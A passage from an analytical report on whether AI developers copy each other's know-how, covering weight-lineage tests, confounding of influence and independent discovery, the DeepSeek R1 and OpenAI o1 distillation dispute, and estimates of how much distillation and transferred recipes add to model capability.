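All of these tests check for inherited weights, so they would not detect a developer that steals a training recipe and starts from new random weights, however closely it follows the recipe.

The Pythia models show how complete this blind spot is. EleutherAI trained two versions of its 12-billion-weight model with the same design, one on a large text collection and the other on the same collection with the duplicates removed, each in a different random order. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested the first version against its own training order and got a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁸⁴. Against the second version's order, the p-value was 0.95, which is no sign of a connection. The test correctly indicated that the two models were independent, even though one organisation had trained both with nearly the same recipe.

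*Stemma* has the same limit by design. Zhang and colleagues included several Qwen families with similar designs and training recipes and counted any match between them as an error. A better version of the test would therefore be even less likely to detect a shared recipe. The weight-spread curves may respond to a shared recipe, but that would make them unreliable evidence of copied weights, because they could not distinguish copying from a shared recipe.

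If Birch applied Alder's reinforcement learning settings to a model that it had pretrained itself, the model would correctly pass every test in this section. Birch could pass even if it had stolen Alder's finished weights, as long as it used them only as a teacher. Bin Adil and Aamir point out that a distilled student shares no weights with its teacher, so comparing weights cannot reveal the distillation. Passing would therefore show only that Birch had not built its model from Alder's weights.

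## Why can the same records fit both influence and independent discovery?

Lineage tests cannot detect a copied recipe, so investigators have to rely on papers, hires, logs and dates. These records mostly show that two developers had some contact and later did similar things. That can also happen when neither learns from the other, because they have the same interests and chips and read the same work. For example, the public record can do little to settle the dispute over whether DeepSeek's R1 owed its ability to reason to OpenAI's o1.

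### Common sources

AI developers read the same papers, test their models on the same public benchmarks, buy similar chips and send staff to the same conferences. Any of these can lead two teams to the same method within a few months of each other.

*Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017), an article on how behaviour spreads between people, distinguishes two ways that connected people can be alike without influencing each other. In homophily, people form a tie because they are already alike. In environmental confounding, people who share a tie are also exposed to the same surroundings, which change them both. Alder and Birch might exchange staff because both already care about training cheaply, which is homophily. Or the same chip shortage might lead both to start compressing their models, which is environmental confounding.

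A researcher could in principle measure all these traits and adjust for them. According to the article, this is generally impossible unless researchers control how the data are collected and can afford very detailed records. To study AI developers this way, they would need to know what each research team was interested in before the two had any contact, which companies are very unlikely to publish.

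### Why contact and resemblance cannot settle it

Even unlimited data of this kind would not solve the problem. Shalizi and Thomas (2010) proved in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* that observing who is connected to whom and what each does cannot, in general, distinguish influence from hidden similarity. In their example, if Ian jumps off a bridge after his friend Joey does, he may be copying Joey, they may have become friends because both like thrills, or the bridge may be collapsing.

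Their argument uses a causal diagram, in which each arrow runs from a cause to its effect. Applied to Alder and Birch, it looks like this:

Alder's earlier method ← Alder's leanings → contact ← Birch's leanings → Birch's later method

"Leanings" are whatever hidden interests make a developer favour a method. The diagram omits the arrow an accuser cares about, which would run straight from Alder's earlier method to Birch's later one, so no developer in it learns from another. Yet the two methods will still be correlated among developers that are in contact. Alder's method is evidence of Alder's leanings. Because similar developers are more likely to be in contact, Alder's leanings are in turn evidence of Birch's, which affect Birch's later method.

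Invented numbers show how strong the effect can be. Half of all developers lean towards reinforcement learning. Two developers with the same leaning are in contact 80% of the time, and two with different leanings 20% of the time. A developer that leans towards reinforcement learning adopts it 90% of the time, and any other developer 10% of the time. No developer influences another. If Alder and Birch are two developers in contact, Birch adopts reinforcement learning 69% of the time when Alder does and 31% of the time when Alder does not. An investigator could easily mistake this gap of 38 percentage points for influence. Influence could produce the same gap, and so could many mixtures of influence and shared leanings, so an investigator cannot tell from the gap alone which occurred.

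Adjusting for Birch's earlier methods doesn't solve this, because they reflect its leanings only imperfectly. The direction of contact is not a safe guide either. Birch may not be learning from Alder even if Birch cites Alder, Alder doesn't cite Birch, and Birch's methods follow Alder's more closely than the reverse. Shalizi and Thomas found a similar asymmetry in a simulated network where a hidden trait drove everyone's behaviour and nobody influenced anyone. It can arise when the people whom others name as friends differ systematically from those who name them.

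Shalizi and Thomas show that researchers can separate the two explanations if they can observe either the traits that lead to contact or the traits that lead to the behaviour. They also mention a study that used as a control a third person who was equally similar but could not exert influence. An investigator could likewise check whether Birch's methods resemble Alder's more than they resemble those of Cedar, a third developer with similar interests whose work Birch could not have seen. Such a developer would be hard to find.

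The proof applies to records of contact and behaviour. Other kinds of record could still show influence, such as an email in which Birch's engineer pastes Alder's settings. The economists who studied hiring faced a form of the same difficulty in their selection problem.

### How often people discover the same thing twice

Independent discovery matters here partly because it is not rare. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, including calculus and natural selection. They argued that an invention becomes likely once the surrounding culture contains the elements it is built from. In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton reported on 264 such cases that he and Elinor Barber had studied. Two people had made the discovery in 179 of them, and three or more had in the other 85.

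Merton thought the true number of independent discoveries was much higher, because scientists often abandon a project when they read that someone else has finished it. This is a serious problem for tracing know-how. If a team at Birch is two months from a result when Alder publishes it, the team will read the paper and use it. The public record will then show Alder's influence, but not that Birch was close to finding the result itself.

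The economist Jacob Schmookler objected that many entries in lists like these put different inventions under one name. The lists also can't show how often discoveries coincide without a count of those that only one person made. But the rate could well be high in a crowded field. Suppose five developers are working on the same problem, and each independently has a 20% chance of solving it in a given six months. If one of them solves it, the chance that at least one of the other four also does so in those six months is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%.

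### Weighing a piece of evidence

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change an investigator's mind. In its odds form, it is:

odds after = odds before × P(evidence if there was influence) / P(evidence if there was independent discovery)

The fraction is the likelihood ratio. If the evidence is about as likely under both explanations, the ratio is close to 1 and the odds hardly change.

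Suppose Alder announces that reinforcement learning has taught its model to reason, but gives no details. Six months later, Birch releases a reasoning model. Before that release, an investigator thought there was a 20% chance that Birch had obtained and used Alder's confidential recipe. If Birch had used the recipe, the chance of it releasing such a model would be 95%. Without the recipe, the chance might still be 80%, because every competitor is now trying to build one. The release is therefore 1.19 times as likely if Birch used the recipe (0.95/0.80). Multiplying the investigator's initial odds of 1 to 4 by 1.19 raises the estimate from 20% to 23%.

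Suppose Birch's model also repeats a strange error that occurs only in Alder's unpublished training data. If Birch had taken the data, its model would show the error 60% of the time, and otherwise one time in 1,000. That ratio of 600 raises the odds that Birch took the data from 1:4 to 150:1, a probability above 99%. This is why the misread bamboo slips were such strong evidence against Llama3-V. If the error were in a public dataset that both companies had downloaded, it might appear nearly as often without any copying, and the ratio would fall towards 1.

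Investigators can also go wrong by treating related pieces of weak evidence as independent. Five items with a likelihood ratio of 1.19 each would raise a 20% probability to 37% only if they were independent given each explanation. If Birch used the same algorithm, test, type of data, answer format and schedule as Alder because both teams had read the same paper, the five items count for little more than one, and the estimate should stay near 23%.

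### Missing records and misleading dates

Failing to find a record means more when the search was thorough. If Birch had received Alder's file, a quick search of its servers might find it 30% of the time. Finding nothing then has a likelihood ratio of 0.7, which lowers a 50% estimate that Birch received the file only to 41%. If the search would find the file 95% of the time, the ratio is 0.05, and finding nothing lowers the estimate to 5%.

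Companies also choose which records to release. Birch may have 200 experiment logs and publish the five that show its own work leading to the new method. Birch could do that even if it had also used Alder's files, so those five logs deserve less weight than five that an outsider picked. Accusers are selective too. The American companies that disclosed copying campaigns in 2026 decided which ones to describe.

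Dates are better at ruling out explanations than at establishing them, because a developer that publishes second may not have learned from the first. Suppose one developer, Alder, finds a method in March and publishes it in September, while a rival, Birch, finds the same method in June and publishes it in October. The public dates suggest that Birch learned the method from Alder's paper. The internal dates rule that out, because Birch had the method before the paper appeared, but Birch could still have learned it through a leak between March and June.

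### What OpenAI revealed about o1

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, a model that wrote out a long chain of thought (intermediate working) before it answered. It solved 74.4% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics exam for American high-school students, compared with 9.3% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o.

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced o1, gave away some valuable information. It attributed o1's reasoning ability to large-scale reinforcement learning on the chain of thought, and reported that the model improved steadily with more of this training and more time to think. It also printed o1-preview's chains of thought for several hard problems, so competitors could see what the reasoning looked like. Three of the people who built o1 later described how it breaks problems into steps and corrects its own errors, in a talk that OpenAI posted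 in October as *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024).

OpenAI did not disclose the algorithm, the scoring method or the training questions. It also showed users only a summary of the raw chains of thought, listing "competitive advantage" among its reasons. In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the programmer Simon Willison took this to mean that OpenAI wanted to stop other developers from training on the reasoning.

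OpenAI's announcement of o1 on 12 September 2024 showed competitors that its approach to reasoning worked, much as GPT-3 had shown Google that large language models were worth building. It may not have been the first hint, because Reuters had reported in July that OpenAI was working on reasoning under the code name Strawberry. Reuters also compared the project to a published Stanford method in which a model trains on its own successful reasoning. An investigator who assumes DeepSeek could not have heard of the idea before 12 September would be off by about two months.

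### What DeepSeek documented about R1

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, 130 days after OpenAI announced o1. Its paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), describes o1 as the first model to improve by reasoning for longer, and compares R1 with it. On the 2024 AIME, R1 scored 79.8% and the full version of o1 scored 79.2%.

The team first built R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model that had only been pretrained. For each mathematics question, the model wrote a group of answers, and a program scored the correct ones 1 and the wrong ones 0. The algorithm, GRPO, then compared each answer's score r with the rest of its group:

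advantage = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

DeepSeek published GRPO in February 2024, seven months before the o1 announcement, so it did not learn this algorithm from that announcement. In GRPO, if 4 of 16 answers to a question are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The advantage sets how strongly training encourages or discourages an answer. R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained with GRPO, improved its AIME score from 15.6% to 77.9% (the first version of the R1 paper gave 71.0%).

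The paper also reports failed attempts. The team tried reinforcement learning on two smaller models and got no meaningful improvement. It also tried scoring each step of the reasoning separately, and searching through possible steps as the Go program AlphaGo searches through moves, but abandoned both. A team that knew only that reinforcement learning on long reasoning worked might have tried all of these, while one with OpenAI's full recipe would have had less reason to.

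The most informative record is Guo and colleagues' count of ten words that suggest a model is checking its work, such as "mistake" and "verify". R1-Zero used these words five to seven times as often by the end of training. "Wait" was nearly absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000. If DeepSeek had trained R1-Zero's starting model on o1's reasoning, we would expect such habits from the beginning.

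Suppose this pattern would appear 70% of the time if R1-Zero learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone, and 10% of the time if its starting model had trained on o1's chains of thought. Someone who initially put the chance that it had trained on them at 50% would then lower it to 12.5%. But DeepSeek made the measurement itself and decided to publish it. If a developer that had used o1's outputs could still produce a convincing curve 40% of the time, perhaps from a separate run, the estimate would fall only to about 36%.

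The curve is also for R1-Zero, whereas the released R1 went through further stages. DeepSeek fine-tuned V3-Base on a few thousand "cold-start" examples of long reasoning before applying reinforcement learning again. The first version of the paper listed several ways the team had explored to collect these examples, including prompting models to write detailed answers, but did not name the models. According to the revised version, R1-Zero wrote the reasoning, software kept the correct and readable answers, and people and DeepSeek's own V3 rewrote them in a more natural style.

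The 130-day gap between o1 and R1 fits both explanations. DeepSeek reports that the final reinforcement learning took about 198 hours for R1-Zero and 80 hours for R1 on 512 chips, less than 12 days in total, so it could have begun these runs well after o1 appeared. The failed experiments must have taken longer, but the paper does not date them.

### Moonshot's model in the same week

Moonshot released its own reasoning model, Kimi k1.5, at almost the same time. *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi k1.5, China's next o1 competitor* (The Decoder, 21 January 2025) reports Moonshot's claim that the model matched or exceeded o1 and R1. According to Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi k1.5* (2025), earlier published work on this kind of reinforcement learning had not produced competitive results. Moonshot got good results with a simple method that, like DeepSeek's, used neither step-by-step scoring nor tree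 search.

The DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5 reports came out together, so neither team could have learned how to build a reasoning model from the other's report. This is an example of the simultaneous inventions that Ogburn and Thomas counted, but it does not show that DeepSeek would have built R1 without o1. Both companies could read OpenAI's o1 announcement, and it probably encouraged both of them. They could also have heard the same rumours or hired from the same universities. Kimi k1.5 makes it less likely that a competitor needed secret information to build a reasoning model, because one public hint is a simpler explanation than two companies both having secret access.

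### The accusation and the answer

In late January 2025, OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had seen some evidence of distillation by DeepSeek, but declined to give details. Bloomberg reported that Microsoft's security researchers had seen people they believed were linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's paid service in autumn 2024. Without the logs, outsiders could not tell whether the data came from o1 or an older model. DeepSeek might have used older models' answers to train V3, which does not reason at length, and that would explain little of R1's ability to do so.

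Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek write that the full version of o1 was hard to reach from mainland China, so they copied its scores from OpenAI's reports. But they used GPT-4 Turbo to grade answers in two of their tests, so they had some access to OpenAI's models.

A peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper appeared in *Nature* in September 2025. DeepSeek told the reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. In the supplementary material, which the revised paper reproduces, DeepSeek said that V3-Base trained only on web pages and e-books. It acknowledged that some of those pages contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers", from which the model may have learned indirectly, but denied adding such answers intentionally in the last phase of pretraining. It also gave July 2024 as V3-Base's knowledge cut-off. If that date is right, the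 web pages could have included answers from GPT-4 but none from o1.

The denial about pretraining does not cover V3's later training on example answers. DeepSeek reused some of those examples for R1 and used V3 to help rewrite R1's cold-start data. If V3 had learned from OpenAI's answers at that stage, those answers could have influenced R1 without anyone copying o1's reasoning.

DeepSeek also tried to show that its method works without exposure to o1. It applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released in August 2024, a month before o1. The resulting model scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own instruction-trained version. On the 2025 exam, which was held after Qwen2-Math-7B's release and so could not have been in its pretraining data, DeepSeek's version scored 18.1% and Alibaba's scored 4.6%. This is good evidence that some improvement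 is possible without o1's outputs, though the resulting model is much weaker than R1.

Others soon repeated the basic result. In January 2025, Jiayi Pan and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, released TinyZero, a small model that learned to check its own work on number puzzles for less than $30 of computing. In March, researchers led by ByteDance reported that their method, DAPO, had raised Qwen2.5-32B to 50% on the 2024 AIME, compared with the 47% DeepSeek had reached with the same base model.

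These replications show that the published recipe can work, but they can't show that DeepSeek followed it. Their starting models may also have been exposed to other models' reasoning during pretraining. *Spurious Rewards* (Rulin Shao and colleagues, 2025) found that one Qwen mathematics model improved a great deal even when its answers were scored at random, while models from other families showed little of this effect. In some models, reinforcement learning may mostly bring out reasoning they had already learned in pretraining.

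### What the evidence supports

| Evidence | Stage | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's announcement and sample reasoning | Access | DeepSeek could learn that the approach worked, as any developer could |
| The R1 paper's credit to o1 | Access, and probable use of the general idea | o1 set the target that DeepSeek was trying to reach |
| OpenAI's and Microsoft's reported observations | Access, and possible transfer of outputs | Nothing firm about o1, because the logs are private |
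| OpenAI answers in V3-Base's web data | Transfer and use of older models' outputs | DeepSeek concedes this, and says it was unintentional |
| R1-Zero's failed experiments and word counts | Use | Reinforcement learning by DeepSeek itself, if the records are complete |
| The Qwen2-Math test and later replications | Gain | The method can improve a model without o1's outputs |
| Kimi k1.5 | None directly | A second company could reach a similar result at the same time |

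DeepSeek almost certainly benefited from knowing that o1 existed, but the evidence that R1's main ability came from copying o1's reasoning is weak. OpenAI hid o1's raw chains of thought, R1-Zero's documented training is enough to explain that ability, and other teams have reproduced the central effect. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who reviewed the R1 paper for *Nature*, could not be completely sure that R1 had not trained on OpenAI's examples, but he thought, based on the replications, that the recipe probably did not need them.

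Nobody outside DeepSeek knows whether its staff deliberately used answers from OpenAI's models in V3's post-training, or whether they learned anything about o1 that OpenAI had not published. It is also unclear how much longer R1 would have taken if OpenAI had kept o1 secret.

### Records that would separate the explanations

DeepSeek's dated experiment logs would be the best evidence on timing. If they included a series of runs from spring 2024 that rewarded correct answers and produced longer reasoning, they would show that the project was under way before the Reuters report and OpenAI's announcement. If they instead showed that the team concentrated on tree search until mid-September and then dropped it within two weeks, the announcement would be the most likely reason. Internal messages from those weeks might include the reason.

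A training-data manifest, which lists every file used at each stage and its source and date, would be the best evidence on distillation. An auditor comparing it with OpenAI's logs would look mainly at V3's post-training examples and R1's cold-start set. Like the error in Alder's private data, a match with an answer that never appeared on the public web would have a likelihood ratio in the hundreds or more. Matches with answers copied across thousands of web pages would add almost nothing to what DeepSeek has conceded.

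DeepSeek has shared part of this material. According to the revised paper, the team gave reviewers its fine-tuning and reinforcement learning data as an attachment, but the paper has "xxx" where the address for the public release should be. The data alone would not show when DeepSeek created them or whether they were complete. An investigator would therefore want to compare them with records that are harder to rewrite afterwards, such as the computing cluster's logs, which show when each job ran, how many chips it used and which files it read.

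## How much of a capability gain can be credited to what was transferred?

Complete logs and training files would show that a developer used a rival's material, but not that the material made its model better. To measure the gain, an investigator must subtract the score the model would have reached without the material from the score it did reach. Nobody has published that comparison for any large commercial model whose developer is accused of copying. Controlled experiments on smaller models suggest that distillation can improve a model as much as several times more computing power would. Two other common measures, how many months followers trail leaders and how little computing power they need to match them, don't separate distillation from other causes of progress.

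### Choosing the counterfactual

In the invented case, Birch's new model solved 70% of a set of programming problems, up from 55%. Crediting Alder's stolen settings with all 15 points assumes that Birch would otherwise have stood still for nine months. Other assumptions give very different answers:

| What Birch would have done without Alder's settings | Score | Gain credited to the settings |
|---|---|---|
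| Kept its old model | 55% | 15 points |
| Trained a new model with more chips and better data | 66% | 4 points |
| Done that, and adopted similar settings from a public paper | 69% | 1 point |

If the paper was published in time and Birch's engineers would have read it, the stolen file added only one point, even though Birch used it.

The same problem arises with distillation, because a developer that loses one teacher model can usually find another. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who helped build the open model Olmo 3, reports in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that the builders of the leading open reasoning datasets have struggled to switch to the strongest models, and that a smaller, unexpected model is often the best teacher. If a freely available model works nearly as well as Claude as a teacher, a rival that trained on millions of Claude's answers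 may have gained little from choosing Claude.

Occasionally a past case comes close to the missing run. In 2020 DeepMind showed that its AlphaFold 2 program could predict protein shapes, but at first it disclosed only an outline of the method. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, describes how a small academic team used that outline to build a similar program, RoseTTAFold, within seven months. RoseTTAFold scored 80.3% on a measure of how closely predictions match real shapes, against 90.2% for AlphaFold 2, and by Epoch's rough estimate it used about half the computing. The gap of about ten points therefore reflects the combined effect of the details DeepMind had held back, its extra computing and its team's skill. The comparison does not show how much the outline contributed, because the academics already had it.

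### Paired training runs

An ablation can estimate how Birch's model would have performed without Alder's settings. Birch, or an auditor with access to its systems, would train two models that differ only in whether they use those settings. Suppose the model with the settings scores 70% and the other scores 66% on a test of 500 problems. Chance gives each score a standard deviation of about 2 points, so the difference between them has a standard deviation of about 2.9 points. The four-point gap is only 1.4 standard deviations and could easily be luck. Birch would need a longer test, and it would have to repeat both runs from different random starting weights.

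A gain in points on one test does not compare directly with a gain on another. Researchers therefore often ask how much more computing the developer would have needed, without the material, to get the same improvement:

computing multiplier = 10^(Δ/b)

Here Δ is the gain in points, and b is the number of points that ten times as much computing would add. The multiplier depends as much on the test as on the material. If b is 8, Birch's four-point gain equals the effect of about 3.2 (10^0.5) times as much computing. On a test where b is 2, the same gain equals the effect of 100 (10²) times as much.

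Comparing full-scale models trained with and without a technique would cost about as much as training the model again, so developers usually run ablations on small models. The results may not hold for larger ones. Moonshot found that the Muon optimizer's advantage shrank as its models grew, until Moonshot modified the method.

### What distillation experiments found

The best-documented case is from January 2025, when DeepSeek trained smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family on answers written by its R1 model. It used 800,000 examples of around 5,000 tokens each, or about 4 billion tokens in total. Epoch AI compares the results by model size, counting only the weights active for each token. MATH is a set of competition problems, and GPQA tests graduate-level science.

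| Model | Active weights | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Even the smallest student kept most of R1's score on MATH, but it scored less than half as high as R1 on the harder AIME. A rival that trained such a student and published only its MATH score would seem to have acquired nearly all of R1's ability.

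Every student in the table had a teacher, but DeepSeek ran one experiment that comes close to showing what a student can do without one. It trained the same 32-billion-weight Qwen model with its own reinforcement learning and no answers from R1, and the model scored 47% on the AIME. The distilled version scored 72.6%, a gain of 25.6 points. The ByteDance-led team later got 50% from that base model with a better algorithm, which reduced the gain credited to distillation to 22.6 points even though the distilled model had not changed. A teacher also seems to matter less to a large student. R1-Zero, which DeepSeek built from the far larger V3-Base without a teacher, scored almost as well as R1 on the AIME.

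Epoch AI estimated how much more pretraining compute the student models would have needed to match their gains from distillation. The estimate was several times more on GPQA and at least hundreds of times more on MATH. Epoch calls this variation suspicious, so it also looked at broader sets of tests. Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only one part of its recipe, so Epoch treats sixfold as an upper bound on the saving from distillation. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer weights than the models that taught them, and human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time. A saving in tokens is different from a saving in weights, and neither converts directly into a saving in compute. Epoch's weak guess is that distillation could give a follower a several-fold saving in compute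 but would probably not make up for having a tenth of a leader's compute.

These experiments probably overstate what a rival would gain by distilling without permission. DeepSeek could train its students on R1's full reasoning, while OpenAI and Anthropic try to hide their models' reasoning. Lambert thinks that answers without the reasoning would be very hard to train on. He also warns, in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, that training on a given teacher's outputs sometimes makes a student worse. DeepSeek owned both the teacher and the training recipe, and it published the students that worked.

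### Months behind the leader

If know-how reaches a rival quickly, the rival should trail by less. Time saved is therefore another measure of gain:

time saved = lag without the transfer − actual lag

Only the actual lag is observable. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that, since January, the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. It scored models on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. For each day, it took the best open model then available and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model had not been significantly better. This test is lenient, because an open model counts as having caught up if it comes out ahead in 5% of statistical resamplings of the scores. If the open model's estimated score must be higher than the closed model's, the average lag is six months.

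Kimi K2.6 illustrates the stricter rule. Moonshot released it on 20 April 2026 with a score of 151.6, above OpenAI's GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, 18 November 2025). K2.6 was therefore at least five months behind at release.

Other estimates vary with the test and the group of models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months in cyber skills and about seven on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. DeepSeek placed its own V4 model three to six months behind the frontier. A LessWrong analysis, *How far behind are open models*, found that the gap is almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones, plausibly because developers train towards the public tests. If the same is true of Epoch's four-month estimate, the real lag could be seven or eight months.

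We would expect a short lag if Chinese developers were distilling American models heavily. We would also expect one if everyone read the same papers, if reinforcement learning was easy to copy once OpenAI showed that it worked, or if the leaders held finished models back for safety tests while competitors released theirs immediately. Epoch's figure also compares open models with closed ones. Some open models are American, and Alibaba keeps its best models closed, so the gap does not measure Chinese distillation in particular.

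Factors that lengthen a developer's lag behind its rivals can hide the effect of factors that shorten it. *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (Uren, 2026) reports that DeepSeek delayed V4 significantly because it first tried, unsuccessfully, to train the model on Huawei's chips. If a shortage of good chips delayed a developer by three months and distillation saved it three months, its lag would be the same as if neither had happened.

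Crediting a gain to a transfer requires estimating how far behind the recipient would have been without it, and that estimate usually rests on judgement. Cottier's estimate for GPT-3 was six months, with a range of 1 to 18 months. Nobody has published a similar estimate for distillation.

In an Interconnects podcast, Lambert put Chinese developers of open models four to six months behind and American ones eight or nine. That difference of two to five months does not measure the value of distilling Claude, because American developers can distil too, and the companies that release open models in the two countries differ in budget, staff and ambition.

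An investigator could learn more from a date when access changed. Suppose providers shut out most distillers in one month. Over the next year, the followers' lag in programming, which they had been distilling, grows from 5 months to 7, while their lag in a skill they had not been distilling grows from 5 to 5.5. The lag in programming has grown by 1.5 months more. Singh and Agrawal used the same calculation for hiring. Such a date may exist, since Anthropic says its new safeguards cut harvesting by 90% to 99%. But if the followers switched to another provider's model, the test would measure only the value of answers from the provider that shut them out.

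### Matching a leader with less computing

Followers often match an older model with far less computing than its developer used, but the saving does not necessarily equal the value of what they learned from the leader. Epoch AI publishes scores and estimates of training computing that allow a rough comparison. Computing is in units of 10²⁴ operations, and the figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 are speculative.

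| Earlier model | Score | Computing | Later model | Score | Computing | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 142.0 | 33 | DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | 142.2 | 4.0 | 8 times |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 142.0 | 33 | gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI), August 2025 | 140.8 | 4.9 | 7 times |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 150.0 | 66 | Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | 148.2 | 5.8 | 11 times |
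| Grok 4, July 2025 | 147.4 | 500 | DeepSeek-V3.2, December 2025 | 146.5 | 4.2 | 119 times |

OpenAI's model is the most informative because the company was already a leader, yet it reached a score close to R1's with only about 20% more computing than DeepSeek used. A developer that was not catching up with anyone could therefore get most of the eightfold saving, although OpenAI could have used its own stronger models as teachers.

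A follower's apparent saving depends heavily on the model it is compared with. DeepSeek's 119-fold saving relative to Grok 4 reflects xAI's heavy use of computing more than DeepSeek's skill or its sources. Epoch AI also considers Grok 4 inefficient for its size.

Turning these savings into yearly rates makes them look even larger. DeepSeek's updated R1 came out 93 days after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and an eightfold saving every 93 days would compound to nearly 4,000-fold in a year. RAND cites an estimate of less than threefold a year for general progress in training methods. It would be wrong to credit the difference to transfer from rivals, because the two rates measure different things. The RAND figure averages over many models and more than a decade. A catch-up rate compares two models and reflects everything that separates them, including published methods, hired staff, distillation, better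 data, a wasteful first attempt by the leader, and the follower's freedom to aim at a known score.

Epoch AI finds that two followers, MiniMax and Zhipu, still spend far more computing on experiments than on their final training runs, so whatever they learn from others has not replaced their own research. But they may be using those experiments to adapt a borrowed method.

### Why shares of credit do not add up

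Even with every training run that an investigator could want, there may be no single correct answer to how much of a gain came from the transferred material. Suppose Birch tests a recipe from Alder on a harder set of problems, with and without more computing power:

| | Old recipe | Alder's recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Old computing budget | 40 | 48 |
| Larger computing budget | 50 | 70 |

The extra computing adds 10 points on its own and the recipe adds 8, but together they add 30, so 12 points appear only when Birch has both. Alder can correctly say that the recipe was worth 20 points, because Birch would have scored 50 without it. Birch can also correctly say that the recipe was worth 8, because that is all it would add with the old computing budget.

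The Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who devised it for sharing the proceeds of cooperation, settles the matter by averaging over every order in which the ingredients could arrive. If the computing arrives first, it adds 10 points and the recipe then adds 20. If the recipe arrives first, it adds 8 and the computing then adds 22. On average, the computing gets (10 + 22)/2 = 16 points and the recipe gets (20 + 8)/2 = 14. Other rules divide the same results differently:

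| Rule | Computing | Recipe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| What each adds to the old model alone | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| What the finished model loses without each | 22 | 20 | 42 |
| The 30 points divided in the ratio 10 to 8 | 16.7 | 13.3 | 30 |
| Shapley value | 16 | 14 | 30 |

An ordinary ablation removes one ingredient at a time from the finished model. Investigators who add up the results of several ablations can therefore credit the ingredients with more improvement than took place, in this case 42 points when the actual gain was 30.

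The Shapley value can change with how the investigator divides up the ingredients. Suppose Birch got the recipe from both a paper and an engineer it hired, and either would have been enough. Ablation gives both of them zero, because removing either one still leaves Birch with the recipe. The Shapley value gives the paper 6 points, the engineer 6 and the computing 18. The computing gets two more points than before, although every score is the same, only because the investigator counted the recipe as two ingredients instead of one. The Shapley value also needs a result for every combination of ingredients, which takes eight training runs for three ingredients and 1,024 for ten.

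Know-how and computing reinforce each other in practice. Epoch AI notes that some innovations, including the transformer, save a larger share of the computing as training runs grow, so the same stolen recipe would be worth more to a developer with 100,000 chips than to one with 10,000.

### How much text the distillers collected

Claims about the importance of distillation usually start from the number of exchanges, which says little until somebody converts it into training text. Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens for each exchange when Anthropic published its February figures, and so put Moonshot's and MiniMax's combined total at 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. Using a lower figure of 1,000 as well gives a wider range, in billions of tokens:

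| Campaign, as Anthropic reported it in 2026 | Exchanges | At 1,000 tokens | At 10,000 | At 25,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, February report | 150,000 | 0.15 | 1.5 | 3.75 |
| Moonshot, February report | 3.4 million | 3.4 | 34 | 85 |
| MiniMax, February report | 13 million | 13 | 130 | 325 |
| Alibaba, September report | 151 million | 151 | 1,510 | 3,775 |

The low figure is plausible because a model has no memory between requests, so programming tools resend the whole session each time. If a session has 50 requests and each adds 1,000 new tokens, the tool sends 1.275 million tokens in total, but only 50,000 of them are new. A training set built from such sessions would be far smaller than the raw traffic.

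RLHF Book's *Lecture 7* lists the open post-training datasets Tülu 3 (2024) at about 500 million tokens and OpenThoughts 3 (2025) at about 10 billion. Olmo 3 used 20 billion tokens of example answers, and Lambert thinks ten times as much would have been reasonable. Even on the low assumption, MiniMax's traffic could therefore have supplied most of a post-training dataset. Alibaba's traffic would have been more than seven times the size of Olmo 3's dataset.

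Interconnects calls DeepSeek's share in February negligible. The content of the traffic supports that judgement better than the volume does. Much of the traffic consisted of requests for Claude to grade answers or to rewrite replies to politically sensitive questions, which would teach a model little about reasoning. The volume was 3.75 billion tokens, close to the 4 billion that DeepSeek used to train its Qwen students.

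Lambert accepts that the larger volumes could "meaningfully improve" a model's post-training, but doubts that distillation is crucial. In reinforcement learning a model must learn from its own attempts, so a rival's answers cannot replace most of the computing. He thinks distillation mainly supplies the first examples when a developer enters a new field, and that it contributes a shrinking share of the final result as developers do more reinforcement learning. Lambert has a stake in the question because he builds open models with synthetic data himself. He also wrote his first analysis before Anthropic reported Alibaba's 151 million exchanges.

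### Testing the official claims

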